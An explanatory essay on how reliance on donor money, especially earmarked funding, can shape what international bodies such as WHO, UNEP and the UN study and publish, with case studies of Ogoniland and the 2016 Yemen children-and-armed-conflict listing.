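# How donor dependence shapes the findings of risk-assessing international bodies

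## How these bodies are paid, and what it means to soften a warning

International risk-assessment bodies are organisations that governments set up together to investigate how dangerous something is and report back. The World Health Organization (WHO) does this for disease, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for radiation and the spread of nuclear material, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) for pollution and environmental damage. The UN human rights office does similar work when its monitors report which governments are abusing people and where worse abuse may follow. Governments have recently begun to build comparable panels for artificial intelligence. Most of these bodies cannot force anyone to act, so their influence depends on a general belief that their warnings follow the evidence.

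These bodies get much of their money from governments they may one day have to warn about. A government can withhold that money or restrict it to certain projects. Staff who depend on it may write less plainly about a large donor than about a small one.

### From question to publication

A finding is a published statement by such a body about the size, cause or source of a risk. On 17 May 2026, for instance, WHO declared an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda a Public Health Emergency of International Concern, its formal alarm. Many decisions precede any such statement.

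Member states adopt a work programme through an assembly or board, and the secretariat (the permanent staff) picks topics within it. A donor who pays for a particular study in effect picks a topic too. These bodies take few measurements of their own. They rely on evidence from national laboratories, health ministries, inspectors, field monitors and published research, and they need a budget to collect it. According to WHO's *Executive Overview* of its results for 2024–25, 66% of countries reported disruptions to disease surveillance after the funding losses of 2025.

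Staff or a panel of outside experts then write a draft, deciding which number to lead with, how much confidence to express and whether to name a country. Other scientists review it, and often governments do too. For some scientific assessments, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Finally, the head of the body decides when and how to publish, and occasionally whether to publish at all.

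Pressure can enter at any of these points, but the evidence it leaves varies widely. If a delegate gets a sentence struck out in review, the earlier draft still exists and somebody may leak it, but a study that was never commissioned has no draft to leak.

### The kinds of money

Assessed contributions are membership fees. Each member state must pay its share under a formula the members agree on. WHO says its fees depend on a country's wealth and population. Anything a government, foundation or company gives beyond these fees is a voluntary contribution, which it can stop making.

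Donors restrict voluntary money to varying degrees. A body may spend core funding on any part of its agreed programme, as it normally can with assessed money. WHO calls the next grade thematic, meaning that the donor names a broad field and leaves the staff some choice within it. Most voluntary money is earmarked, which means that the donor has tied it to a theme, country or project, often with a deadline for spending it. Bodies commonly hold such money in a trust fund, a separate account for a stated purpose. When a single government earmarks aid and an international body spends it, aid specialists call it multi-bi aid, because it combines a bilateral choice with multilateral spending. One reason donors earmark is that they need to justify the expense to a parliament at home.

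WHO's revenue in 2025 was $3.1 billion, of which 83% was voluntary contributions and 13% assessed contributions, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* (2026). Only 8% of the voluntary money in WHO's programme budget was fully flexible or thematic. That share appears to have fallen from nearly 13% in 2022–23 and about 11% in 2024, based on calculations from WHO's figures, though the bases may not match exactly.

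WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) gives a more favourable figure, with flexible funds making up 42% of the money for the "base" programme. Both figures are right. The base programme leaves out polio eradication and emergency operations, and the 42% consists of assessed contributions (19%), core voluntary contributions (9%) and "programme support costs" (14%), an overhead charge that WHO takes from donor-funded projects. A third of the flexible money therefore shrinks whenever the earmarked money does.

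Flexible core funding can also depend heavily on one donor. WHO's *Voluntary contributions by fund and by contributor, 2024* (2025) lists the United Kingdom as paying $189 million of the $277 million in WHO's core voluntary account, more than two-thirds of it. The United States, the largest voluntary contributor that year with $447 million, paid nothing into that account. If the United Kingdom had stopped contributing, WHO would have lost less money than if the United States had stopped, but far more of its freedom to decide how to spend its funds.

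The UN human rights office draws on two sources of more nearly equal size, the regular budget, which comes from states' assessed contributions to the United Nations, and voluntary donations. For 2025, Inter Press Service reported, member states had approved a regular budget of $246 million, of which the office received $191.5 million. It also asked donors for $500 million and got $257.8 million. Voluntary money was about 57% of what the office received. Had states paid the regular budget in full, the share would have been 51%, so some of the office's dependence on donors comes from members not paying their dues. ISHR's *UN financial crisis* (2026), from a Geneva human rights group, records that the office had received only a fifth of its 2026 regular budget by 9 February, and that this budget was $25 million smaller than the year before.

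UNEP depends heavily on voluntary contributions. The legal scholar Daugirdas put their share of its funding at 95% in *Funding Global Governance* (2021), a figure that is too old to describe UNEP's present accounts but still shows what type of body it is. At the IAEA, assessed contributions largely pay for inspection, while help to countries that want nuclear techniques for medicine or farming relies on voluntary money. A parent body's finances are a poor guide to those of its agencies. Assessed contributions were the main source of income in 2025 for the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO agency that judges whether substances cause cancer, according to its *Annual Financial Report Year 2025*.

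Members are legally obliged to pay assessed contributions, but the money still depends on their willingness to pay. WHO's members agreed in 2025 to raise these fees, partly because they saw assessed money as safer than voluntary money, yet unpaid assessed contributions reached $184 million by the end of that year. The United States accounted for three-quarters of that year's arrears, and another 46 member states had also failed to pay on time. The United Nations is owed more. *Cut to the Quick* (Hendra, 2026) puts the American debt to the regular budget at $2.04 billion, and describes a diplomatic note in which the United States offers to pay a significant part of its 2026 dues if the Secretary-General carries out nine reforms. In practice, an assessed contribution with such a condition is hard to tell from a voluntary one.

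### What counts as softening

A body softens a finding when it publishes one that is weaker, later or vaguer than its own evidence and rules would have produced without pressure. The subject is difficult mostly because this definition compares a real document with a hypothetical one.

A body can soften a warning in several ways, as this invented case shows. Suppose its scientists have traced the mercury in a shared river to one smelter in a member state, and its rules require a public report within six months that identifies the source. The report might give the mercury levels but omit the paragraph about the smelter. It might be complete but appear two years late, after the state has renewed the smelter's licence. It might say that "industrial activity in the basin may contribute" to contamination, which is true but too vague to act on. Or the body might spend the year studying mercury from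 small gold mines, so that nobody ever takes a sample below the smelter.

The last form of softening, in which the body never studies a question, fits the definition awkwardly because the body has no evidence to compare with its silence. Its silence has to be compared instead with what its mandate and usual way of choosing topics would have led it to study. These rules are often loose, so this form is the hardest for an outsider to prove and the easiest for a secretariat to deny, sometimes sincerely.

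Pressure can be an open threat to cut funds, or a staff member's private expectation that a donor would be angry, even if the donor never raised the matter. Daugirdas has both in mind in warning that staff may respond to "subtle or overt pressure" by holding back criticism of a state to keep its contributions. Daugirdas considers two kinds of work especially vulnerable: judging how member states behave, and setting standards, where a donor may want to protect a domestic industry. Standard-setting can suffer even if no donor interferes, because people are less likely to follow a standard they suspect somebody has bought.

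Many warnings are softened for legitimate reasons. A reviewer may discover that the river samples came from a dirty flask, or a government may point out that the smelter closed in March. The final version is then milder than the draft because the body's rules worked. A difference between the draft and the published text is therefore a reason to ask why the text changed, but it proves little until the reason is known.

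Softening is hard to distinguish from a lack of money. Hendra reports that the UN human rights office carried out fewer than half as many monitoring missions in 2025 as in 2024, reduced its presence in 17 countries and cut 300 jobs. Fewer monitors will surely produce fewer findings. If donors cut their aid across the board, the resulting loss of capacity is bad, but it is not softening. It is softening if a donor withdrew money to stop a particular mission, or if managers who had to drop half their missions began with the ones that would annoy a remaining donor. In either case, outsiders see only that a mission did not take place.

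Nobody can read the report a body would have written without donor influence, so researchers have to approximate it. They can compare early drafts with the final text, or compare two bodies that worked from the same evidence. With enough findings, they can also test whether a body treats its large donors more gently than it treats other states with a similar record. But this last method would also show a gap if the body wrote fairly about its donors and too harshly about everyone else.

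### Two measures of dependence

Two measures make it easier to check the common complaint that an international body relies on too few donors. Donor exposure is the share of a body's yearly budget that one donor could stop within a year. The concentration index, which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, covers all the donors at once. It is the sum of the squares of each donor's share of income, so large shares count for much more than small ones. The index is 1 if a single donor pays for everything and falls towards 0 as the money spreads out. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized donors that would produce the same index.

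Suppose two bodies each receive $100 million a year, all of it voluntary and renewed annually. Body A has three donors, who give $40 million, $35 million and $25 million. Its exposure to the largest is 40%, and its index is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345, about the same as if it had 2.9 equal donors. Body B has forty donors who give $2.5 million each. Its exposure to each is 2.5%, and its index is 40 × 0.025² = 0.025. If a donor left, Body B could make up the difference by leaving a few posts vacant, but Body A would have to close departments.

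One measure can also change while the other stays the same. If Body A's largest donor commits $30 million of its $40 million for three years under an agreement it cannot break, exposure to that donor falls to 10%, and the second donor, at 35%, becomes the larger risk. The index stays at 0.345 because it is calculated from each donor's share of funding, regardless of how quickly the donor could stop paying.

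Signed funding agreements may not hold in practice. WHO books a voluntary contribution as revenue once it and the donor have signed a binding agreement. But when the United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave, several of its agreements ended at once, with $259 million unspent. WHO also stopped counting on American dues and cut the assessed income it expected for 2024–25 from $1,148 million to $887 million. The unspent money and the reduction in expected dues total about $520 million. Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization* puts the whole gap through 2025 at roughly $600 million and the American share of the budget at nearly a fifth. A body's exposure to a donor is therefore best measured by what the donor could stop paying in practice, including dues and signed commitments.

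The index for WHO is surprisingly low. Seven contributors (the United States, the Gates Foundation, the vaccine alliance Gavi, the United Kingdom, Germany, the European Commission and the European Investment Bank) gave about 60% of the voluntary money for its programme budget in 2024. Their squared shares add up to 0.06, and the remaining donors raise the total slightly, so WHO's voluntary income was about as concentrated as if it had at most sixteen equal donors. Daugirdas noted in 2021 that Qatar and Saudi Arabia supplied more than 80% of the budget of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, which gives an index of at least 0.32, close to that of the invented Body A.

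WHO had a difficult 2025 despite having the equivalent of sixteen equal donors, partly because the calculation wrongly assumes that donors act independently. Hendra describes other large donors either cutting aid before the United States did or quickly following it. If fifteen of Body B's forty donors followed one government's lead, that government would in effect control 37.5% of the budget, almost as much as the largest donor at Body A. Donors may also fund one another. The calculation for WHO counts Gavi and the Gates Foundation as two donors, although the foundation is one of Gavi's main funders.

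A donor's share of an organisation's whole budget can be much smaller than its share of a single programme. The United States provided nearly a fifth of WHO's budget, but according to Swissinfo it provided about half of the money for tuberculosis and 75% of the money for HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases. The people who write a finding work in a particular programme and have their own salaries to think about. Body B could have an exposure of 2.5% while a single donor paid for the entire unit that studies smelters.

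Neither number shows whether a donor would use its position, or whether somebody else would fill the gap. After the American announcement, for example, China promised WHO an extra $500 million over 2025 to 2030, which reduced WHO's dependence on the United States but increased its dependence on China. Governments can also withhold things other than money. A state that gives Body B its $2.5 million may have a seat on its governing board, or own the riverbank where the scientists need to take their samples.

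## What donors gain by earmarking, and which risks get studied

A state on the board of Body B, the invented organisation with forty equal donors, has one voice in forty when the board decides what to study. If the same state offers the staff $2.5 million for a survey of mercury from small gold mines, it can more or less decide alone. Since the early 2010s, a group of political scientists has worked out the consequences of this difference. Nearly all of them study development aid, so applying their results to risk assessment takes some care.

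### One agent, many principals

Economists call a person who hands over a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. A homeowner hires a roofer who knows more about roofs, and so cannot easily tell whether the roofer has cut corners. Governments are principals in the same position when they set up an international body. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, give three reasons why the body's staff keep a good deal of freedom. The mandate has to leave room for judgement, or there would be no point in employing experts. The members disagree with one another, so they rarely combine to discipline the staff. And delegates depend on the staff for the memos and proposals they vote on.

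Under core funding, the members argue, vote and give the staff a single set of instructions. An earmark adds a separate contract between the staff and one donor, with its own purpose, reports and end date. The donor can still use the body's experts, country offices and reputation, without having to persuade the other members.

Graham (2015) argued in *Money and multilateralism* that funding rules are a form of governance. Compulsory dues fit the usual picture of states deciding together how money is spent, while restricted voluntary contributions let individual donors decide. Graham concluded that the United Nations had become "increasingly bilateral" without any amendment to its Charter.

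In *The institutional design of funding rules at international organizations* (2017), Graham traced how the UN's economic development bodies came to allow earmarking and found that the sponsors of the change were mostly states that liked the United Nations and wanted it to do more. They therefore had a reason to introduce rules that gave donors more flexibility and control over their gifts. In the mid-1960s, for example, the Netherlands and some others offered the UN Development Programme money for "special industrial services". The programme dropped its ban on earmarking in 1967, decades before earmarks came to dominate its income.

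Graham and Serdaru (2020), in *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design*, found that rich states also sought earmarking in climate finance to make up for weak voting power. They could rely on their votes at climate funds attached to the development banks, where votes depend on money, but they pressed for rules that let donors earmark freely at funds inside the UN system, where norms of equality between states are strong. If that pattern holds elsewhere, earmarking should matter most at bodies such as WHO, whose assembly gives every member one vote.

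*Trojan Multilateralism* (Sridhar and Woods, 2013) gave the practice its best-known name, using WHO as the main example. The name refers to wealthy governments bringing national goals into international bodies inside what looked like gifts, as the Greeks brought soldiers into Troy. WHO's two-year budget grew from $1,647 million in 1998–99 to $4,227 million in 2008–09, while the share from outside the regular budget rose from 49% to 77%. By those figures, the regular budget grew by about a seventh and the voluntary money quadrupled.

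Sridhar and Woods also believed that governments were copying the successful model of single-purpose health funds, such as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. These funds rely on voluntary money and have to show results to get more of it. Donors liked this arrangement and wanted something similar inside the older bodies.

Sridhar and Woods also describe limits on donor control. WHO's Director-General appoints the members of its expert panels, and they report to the Director-General, whereas the Global Fund's outside experts report to a board that includes donors. WHO's six regional offices elect their own heads and largely run themselves, so even an attentive donor has trouble finding out what they do. A donor could therefore redirect WHO's money fairly easily and still know less than the staff about any particular subject. This ignorance partly protects WHO's findings,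 because a donor who does not know what the evidence shows is badly placed to ask for a weaker account of it.

### Influence at the World Bank

The World Bank lends to poorer countries and publishes a lot of research about them. It earns income from its loans and investments, so it needs donations less than WHO does. In *Trust funds as a lever of influence at international development organizations*, Reinsberg (2017) chose to study the Bank partly for that reason, expecting that any donor influence found there would be stronger at bodies with less money of their own. The study is based on 75 interviews with donor representatives and staff at the Bank's headquarters in July and August 2013.

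Most of the influence interviewees described came when donors and staff first negotiated a trust fund's purpose. Donors had a say over individual projects less often, mainly in funds with a single donor or on subjects new to the Bank. The rules for funds with several donors forbade earmarking, but donors wrote "preferences" into the agreements and staff usually met them.

Medium-sized donors cared most about influence. A small contributor cannot pressure the Bank by threatening to leave, because the Bank barely depends on its money, but it can offer extra money for something new. The Nordic countries did this to bring human rights into the Bank's work. The American director on the Bank's board was less sure that the United States used trust funds to steer the Bank, telling Reinsberg that the country had "other levers" as the largest shareholder. An experienced official disagreed and called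 the United States the worst abuser of all.

The Bank's staff had few complaints about donors joining them on project visits. They complained far more about research, which is where the interviews bear most directly on whether donors shape findings. Staff warned that trust funds were replacing the Bank's own research budget. In the 2013 financial year, the United Kingdom financed almost all the work on the *World Development Report*, the Bank's flagship annual publication, and this funding caused heated debate on the board. One director from a large donor country worried that trust funds paid for half of the Bank's knowledge products.

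Some staff also complained that donors wanted to "clear" reports before the Bank released them. They said this was common among the Swedish, British, Norwegian, Dutch and Korean aid authorities and the European Commission, and less common among the American, Spanish, Italian and Irish authorities. A programme manager said donors had asked to comment on research results before publication.

Asking to comment on a report is harmless in itself, since governments and outside scientists comment on drafts at most international bodies. A right to clear a report is more serious because the donor could refuse to approve it. But Reinsberg gives no example of a donor using this right to change a conclusion, and nobody compared drafts with published texts. The interviews record what people at the Bank believed about influence in 2013. Reinsberg reasonably argues that these beliefs matter because staff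 act on what they think donors want, whether or not they are right.

The interviewees also contradicted one another. Senior managers tended to say that donors did not interfere once a fund was running. But a programme manager lower down described how a selection committee might weigh a proposal from Panama against one from Uganda. If the donors knew Uganda better, they would be more critical of the project in Panama, so Uganda would be more likely to get the money even if no donor asked for this.

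Staff could still refuse donors' demands. A legal adviser said that the Bank could not accept money with conditions that broke its operating rules, and gave the American "ABC" approach to HIV prevention as an example. A regional coordinator told Reinsberg that donors "push hard, but we say 'no'". Regional departments, which had their own lending programmes, could refuse more easily than the global units at headquarters that produced much of the research.

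### What the large datasets measure

Interviews cannot show how widespread earmarking is or what it does on average, so researchers needed counts. In *Tracking earmarked funding to international organizations*, Reinsberg, Heinzel and Siauwijaya (2024) assembled the Earmarked Funding Dataset, which lists 342,812 earmarked aid activities between 1990 and 2020, covering nearly 50 donors and more than 340 international organisations. Using official aid statistics, Heinzel and colleagues estimate that the earmarked share of development organisations' resources rose from almost nothing in 1990 to more than half in 2020. Core funding stayed roughly flat, so most of the earmarked money was in addition to it.

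Heinzel and colleagues then asked whether earmarked projects go worse than others. They compared 7,571 projects approved between 1990 and 2020 at the World Bank, three regional development banks and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. More than 6,000 were World Bank projects, for which the Bank's own evaluators had rated the Bank's performance from 1 to 6. They counted a project as earmarked if trust funds paid for any of it, and they compared projects in the same country, sector and year of approval as far as their statistical model allowed.

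Earmarked projects scored about 0.07 points lower, roughly as if seven in every hundred had dropped by one grade and the rest had stayed the same. They also cost about one and a half times as much to supervise each year. Heinzel and colleagues attribute this to staff spending time on reporting to donors and keeping up relations with them, which leaves less time for the project.

Donors may earmark money for pet projects that would have gone badly anyway. To account for this, the researchers made use of donors' preference for some types of loan. Trust funds contributed to about 80% of the Bank's traditional investment loans but only about 35% of its loans for policy reform. The researchers used loan type and year to predict how likely a project was to have earmarked money, and estimated the gap in ratings from only that part of the variation. When they did this, the gap grew to nearly half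 a point.

This larger estimate deserves less trust than the small one. The method works only if the type of loan affects the rating through earmarking alone, once the model allows for how other projects of that type performed. Heinzel and colleagues found that the result survives small violations of this assumption. But the same method implies that earmarking multiplies supervision costs by about twenty, which is hard to believe.

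Among the other four organisations, only the African Development Bank showed a statistically reliable loss. The agricultural fund's earmarked projects did slightly better than its other projects, though the difference could be chance. The researchers found no loss when they used ratings of what the projects achieved. Earmarking seems to make organisations a little clumsier and much more expensive to run, but its effect on results in the field is unclear.

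Earmarked funding also varies with who governs the donor state. Tokhi and Zimmermann (2025), in *The far right and international organizations*, used the earmarking data to compare governments with and without far-right parties in 37 donor states from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, between 1990 and 2020. Governments that included a far-right party gave international organisations almost 30% less earmarked money than other governments did, but their direct aid to other countries did not fall. An earlier draft, *The Far Right and Earmarked Funding of International Organizations* (2024), reported that these governments attached no more conditions to the money they gave than other governments did.

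According to the study, these governments wanted aid to reduce migration, but most international bodies have mandates that prevent them from, for example, helping only certain nationalities. The governments therefore sent their money elsewhere. The Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026), an account of the same research for general readers, adds that they gave less to the UN refugee agency, whose job is to protect refugees, and more to the International Organization for Migration, which has the broader aim of managing migration. When these governments did fund the refugee agency, they were much more likely than others to pay for returning migrants to their home countries.

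A parliamentary election in a donor country can therefore change which of a risk-assessing body's programmes have money, even if nobody dislikes any of its reports. Good rules can also reduce a body's funding. The refugee agency's mandate limited what donors could make it do, and some of them gave it less money.

### The donors' defence

Donor governments have reasonable answers to much of this. A minister who gives $50 million to a common budget cannot tell parliament what it bought. Domestic auditors and evaluators have become more demanding since the 1990s. A separate account with its own reports lets a government say how many children were vaccinated or wells dug. World Bank staff told Reinsberg that this pressure grew after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments had to justify aid while cutting spending at home.

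Donors also had reason to want more transparency. Sridhar and Woods report that in 2011 the British aid ministry reviewed 43 multilateral organisations and rated only two, both single-purpose funds, as strong on transparency and accountability. The reviewers noted that WHO had no formal disclosure policy and published too little about particular programmes. A government that read this could sensibly prefer to fund a project whose budget it could inspect.

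A second defence of earmarking is that it rewards good work. Reinsberg and colleagues tested this by combining their dataset with evaluations of 32 organisations between 2009 and 2020 by the Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network, a group of donor governments that jointly reviews the bodies it funds. They checked whether an organisation's funding changed with its ratings, relative to other organisations' funding in the same years. Organisations that achieved better development outcomes received more earmarked money but not more core money.

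So the defence holds up in part, although donors themselves judge what counts as good performance. The reward is still strange, because an organisation that proves it can be trusted gets more earmarked money, which leaves its managers in control of a smaller share of the budget. Reinsberg and colleagues add that organisations carry the financial risk of reform, since they have to pay for improvements first and hope that donors notice.

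A better argument for earmarking than either of these, at least for risks, is that it can fund work on questions that members acting together may not want asked. In the invented river case, the state with the smelter may sit on the governing board and have allies there, and a majority may prefer to study something else. One donor with $2 million and a separate contract could still pay for the samples. The Nordic countries used a World Bank trust fund in much this way, to raise human rights at an institution that had been slow to address them.

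All of this research measures how much money governments earmarked and for whom, whether evaluators liked the resulting projects, and what the projects cost to supervise. It hardly ever examines the content of findings. No dataset described above records whether a report named a polluter, how much confidence it expressed or what a draft contained before a donor read it. The complaints about clearing reports at the World Bank are a rare exception, and they are a few remarks in a study about something else. The performance results fall well short of proving that earmarking leads organizations to soften warnings. The research does support a claim about an earlier stage of the work, the choice of what to study.

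### How an earmark chooses the question

Suppose a body divides $20 million of core funding equally among ten risks, and a donor then adds $8 million for one of them. That risk now has $10 million, or 36% of the $28 million budget, and the other nine still have $2 million each. But the body now has five times as many people working on that risk as on any other, so it will probably publish more about it, notice changes in it sooner and know relatively less about the others.

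If the donor had instead moved the $8 million out of its core contribution, the total would still be $20 million. The favoured risk would have $9.2 million, and each of the others would be cut by 40% to $1.2 million. Whether earmarks do harm depends a good deal on whether they add to core money or replace it. Until 2020 they mostly added to it. The OECD's *Funding to the multilateral development system* (2026) reports that growth in multilateral funding reversed sharply in 2024, and warns of a greater risk that earmarked money will displace core contributions.

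WHO's figures for 2008–09, which Sridhar and Woods collected, show that voluntary funding favored infectious disease more heavily than the regular budget, which the members allocated together. Infectious disease got 25% of the regular budget and 60% of the voluntary money. Non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes, got 8% of the regular budget and 3.9% of the voluntary money. For every dollar spent on non-communicable disease, about $3 went to infectious disease in the regular budget and about $15 in the voluntary money.

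If those percentages apply to WHO's whole budget, non-communicable disease received about $127 million in voluntary money and about $77 million from the regular budget. Donors therefore provided most of its funds, despite giving it a tiny share of what they spent. Sridhar and Woods considered that the regular budget roughly matched the burden of disease, but the 8% that members chose to give these illnesses looks low, since they cause most of the world's deaths.

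The most detailed study of a single donor appeared in October 2025. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London identified the grants to WHO in the Gates Foundation's public list of more than 36,000 grants. BMJ Group's summary, *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants* (2025), reports that the foundation made 640 grants to WHO between 2000 and 2024, worth $5.5 billion. The table shows where the money went. Its rows overlap, because a grant for polio vaccine counts under polio, vaccines and infectious disease.

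| Purpose of Gates Foundation grants to WHO, 2000–2024 | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease, all kinds | $4.5 billion | over 80% |
| Polio | $3.2 billion | almost 60% |
| Vaccines and related projects | $2.9 billion | over half |
| Strengthening health systems | $37.4 million | 0.7% |
| Water and sanitation | $11.8 million | 0.2% |
| Non-communicable disease | not stated | under 1% |

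The last row depends on how one sorts the grants. CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues* (2025), from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, lists $58.5 million for cervical cancer and $51.8 million for smoking, together about 2% of the total. Most cervical cancer follows a viral infection and a vaccine can prevent it, so the researchers could reasonably have left it out of the non-communicable group. Either way, the share is very small compared with the 74% of deaths worldwide that non-communicable diseases cause.

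The foundation supplied 9.5% of WHO's revenue between 2010 and 2023. Its share of WHO's polio funding was much larger, at 56.5% in 2022–23 according to CIDRAP. The United States also supplied a larger share of WHO's HIV and tuberculosis funding than of its total revenue.

WHO's interest in polio predates the foundation. Its member states resolved to eradicate the disease in 1988 but did not fully fund the work. A spokesperson for the foundation told CIDRAP that governments should fund and lead WHO, and that the foundation hoped its own share would shrink. WHO replied that work on one disease can strengthen a country's health services in general. The Queen Mary researchers put much of the blame on the member states, which for four decades failed to raise their dues in line with WHO's needs. They object that a subject favored by neither the foundation nor any other large donor becomes a "pocket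 of poverty" in WHO's budget.

Other donors had much the same preferences as the foundation, so its influence did not set WHO's priorities apart from theirs. *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning* reports that donors gave $332 billion in aid for particular diseases between 2000 and 2022, of which 2.5% went to non-communicable disease. Over those 23 years, cardiovascular disease received $0.6 billion, while HIV and other sexually transmitted infections received $112.4 billion. Forty donors with the same preferences give a body no more variety than one donor would, even if its concentration index is low.

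These figures cover spending on all of WHO's work, and most of the money bought vaccines, staff and clinics. Warnings depend on the small part that pays people to count cases and analyse samples. It is reasonable to expect this money to go to the same diseases as the rest, since a polio programme needs to find every case and so pays for laboratories and field officers. A health ministry with no diabetes programme has less reason to count diabetics. Sridhar and Woods feared that earmarking would erode WHO's global monitoring as expertise moved to favoured subjects, but neither they nor the studies of grants measured this effect.

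When few staff work on a subject, WHO may issue warnings about it later and on thinner evidence. This differs from softening findings in the ordinary sense. WHO has published plain warnings about heart disease, tobacco and salt for years, and nobody has shown that a vaccine donor asked it not to.

### UNEP and the oil of Ogoniland

UNEP depends even more clearly on project funding. Members contribute voluntarily to its core account, the Environment Fund, for which UNEP suggests an amount to each of them. The fund has supplied well under a third of UNEP's income in recent years, and most of the rest is earmarked. The periodic *Global Environment Outlook*, whose summary has normally needed governments' approval, is a general survey of the planet. Much of UNEP's detailed fieldwork on particular places happens only when someone requests it and someone funds it.

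Shell pumped oil in Ogoniland, in Nigeria's Niger Delta, from the 1950s until 1993, when it withdrew after mass protests. Many residents held the company responsible for the pollution there, which the Nigerian government later asked UNEP to investigate. Shell's Nigerian company paid about $10 million for the study on behalf of the joint venture that owned the oilfields, on the principle that a polluter should pay. The Nigerian state oil company held 55% of that venture, so the government that requested the study was also the majority partner in the business under investigation.

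Shell's funding of UNEP's oil spill investigation looked bad, and in August 2010 it appeared to have influenced the findings. The *Guardian* reported that the investigation would almost entirely clear Shell, because a UNEP official had told journalists that 90% of the spills came from people stealing oil and only 10% from faulty equipment and negligence. Campaigners were furious and pointed to Shell's funding. UNEP replied that the percentages were official Nigerian figures and that it had not finished its own study.

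The final report, *Environmental Assessment of Ogoniland*, came out a year later, in August 2011, and was severe. UNEP's team had examined more than 200 locations and studied 69 contaminated sites in detail. At one village, Nisisioken Ogale, families were drinking from wells that contained benzene, which causes cancer, at more than 900 times the WHO guideline level. The wells were near a pipeline belonging to the Nigerian state oil company. UNEP wrote that Shell's company had not followed its own maintenance procedures. Of 15 sites it had recorded as cleaned up, 10 were still more polluted than its own standards allowed. UNEP estimated that restoring the area could take 25 to 30 years and proposed an initial fund of $1 billion.

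UNEP also criticised Nigeria's regulators, including a spill agency that relied on the oil companies for transport to the spills. UNEP therefore faulted the company that paid for the study, the state that asked for it and the officials meant to supervise both, so it seems unlikely that the findings were softened to protect any of them.

The report might still raise suspicion because it discussed theft and illegal refining as growing causes of damage but did not say what overall share of past spills was caused by thieves and what share by the industry, the question at the centre of the 2010 row. The likeliest reason is that soil and water samples cannot show who broke a pipe twenty years earlier. A body that published a percentage would have had to take it from the government or the companies, as the official in 2010 had done.

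Several things may explain why the payment did not lead to a gentler report. Shell's money was probably no more than about 5% of one year of UNEP's income, spread over several years, and Shell was not a regular donor whose next gift the staff had to consider. Press coverage in 2010 had also made any leniency easy to spot. But it is impossible to tell from this case which of these mattered, and it is only one case. It became famous because the findings were so harsh, and a study that its sponsor had quietly softened would have attracted much less attention.

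The terms of the study limited it to Ogoniland, however, which covers roughly 1,000 square kilometres and had produced no oil for nearly two decades when UNEP's team arrived. The Niger Delta covers about 70,000 square kilometres, and companies were still pumping oil in much of it. UNEP has not carried out a survey as large as the Ogoniland one elsewhere in the delta.

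## Threats to withdraw money over a finding

Shell was never a regular donor to UNEP, so it had no annual contribution to cancel when the Ogoniland study turned out badly for it, but a government that pays every year does have one. Money can soften a finding most directly when a body names a member as the cause of some harm and the member lets the head of the body know that its payments are in danger. The head then publishes the finding, changes it or drops it.

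Documents usually survive from the first and last steps, but the threat between them may be made by telephone. The donor can then deny it, and the head of the body may prefer not to mention it. The best-known example is public largely because a UN Secretary-General talked about it at a press conference.

### The Saudi-led coalition in Yemen

The Secretary-General reports to the Security Council each year on what wars have done to children. An annex lists the armies and armed groups that recruit, kill, injure or abduct children, or attack their schools and hospitals. Governments hate appearing on it, partly because it puts them alongside groups such as Islamic State and the Taliban, which were both on the 2016 list.

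In March 2015 a coalition led by Saudi Arabia began air strikes on Yemen, where an armed movement called the Houthis had taken the capital. According to the United Nations' *Children and armed conflict* (2016), UN staff verified 1,953 child casualties there in 2015, about six times as many as the year before. They attributed 1,177 of these (60%) to the coalition, including 510 deaths, and 389 to the Houthis. They also verified 101 attacks on schools and hospitals and attributed nearly half to the coalition. The report's annex listed both sides. On numbers alone, the case for listing the coalition was strong. The UN added a Nigerian militia to the same list after verifying a little over 50 cases, though for the different offence of recruiting children.

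The United Nations released the report at the start of June 2016. *U.N. chief blasts Saudi pressure after Yemen coalition blacklisting*, a Reuters story in Metro US, describes what followed. Diplomatic sources said the Saudi foreign minister called the UN's head of political affairs several times to complain. The Saudi ambassador then met the Deputy Secretary-General. Jordan, the United Arab Emirates and Bangladesh also protested to the office of Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, and diplomats said Egypt, Kuwait and Qatar did too. Within days Ban took the coalition off the list and accepted a Saudi proposal to review the matter.

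Ban explained the removal on 9 June, calling it one of his most painful decisions, according to the United Nations' *Full Transcript of Secretary-General's Press Encounter*. He said he had to consider that millions of other children would suffer if, "as was suggested to me, countries would de-fund many UN programmes", and mentioned children in Palestine, South Sudan, Syria and Yemen itself. He also said that he stood by the report and that its content would not change.

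That statement makes the case unusually clear because Ban himself more or less acknowledged softening the finding. He said the evidence was sound but removed the name anyway, for a reason unrelated to who had killed whom.

The evidence about who made the threat is weaker. Ban gave no sum and did not say who had made the suggestion. When a reporter asked whether he believed Saudi Arabia had threatened him, he talked about complaints over the facts and keeping UN operations going. That August, NDTV reported that Riyadh had denied making threats. Both accounts could be true if somebody else passed on the warning, or if Saudi officials hinted at consequences without considering this a threat. This uncertainty made little difference to the list, because Ban acted on what he believed.

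His second explanation was that governments objected to sharing a list with terrorist groups, and he said the UN might list states separately. That objection was about presentation, so he could have addressed it without removing anyone from the list.

The formal correction, dated 24 June, is a one-sentence addendum to the United Nations' *Children and armed conflict* (2016) that removed the coalition from the annex "pending review" and changed nothing else. The text still included the casualty figures and the paragraph explaining why the coalition had been listed. But the annex is the part that newspapers report, and it still named government forces from much poorer countries, including Afghanistan's police and the army of the Democratic Republic of Congo.

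The public could see the change only because the UN made it after publishing the report. The UN had consulted the states concerned while preparing the report. At the press conference, a journalist from Al-Arabiya said to Ban that in 2015 he had taken Israel off the list before publication, after talks with the Israelis and the Americans. Ban's reply did not mention Israel. If the Saudis had persuaded him in April, the list published in June would have left out the coalition, and readers would have had much less reason to ask why.

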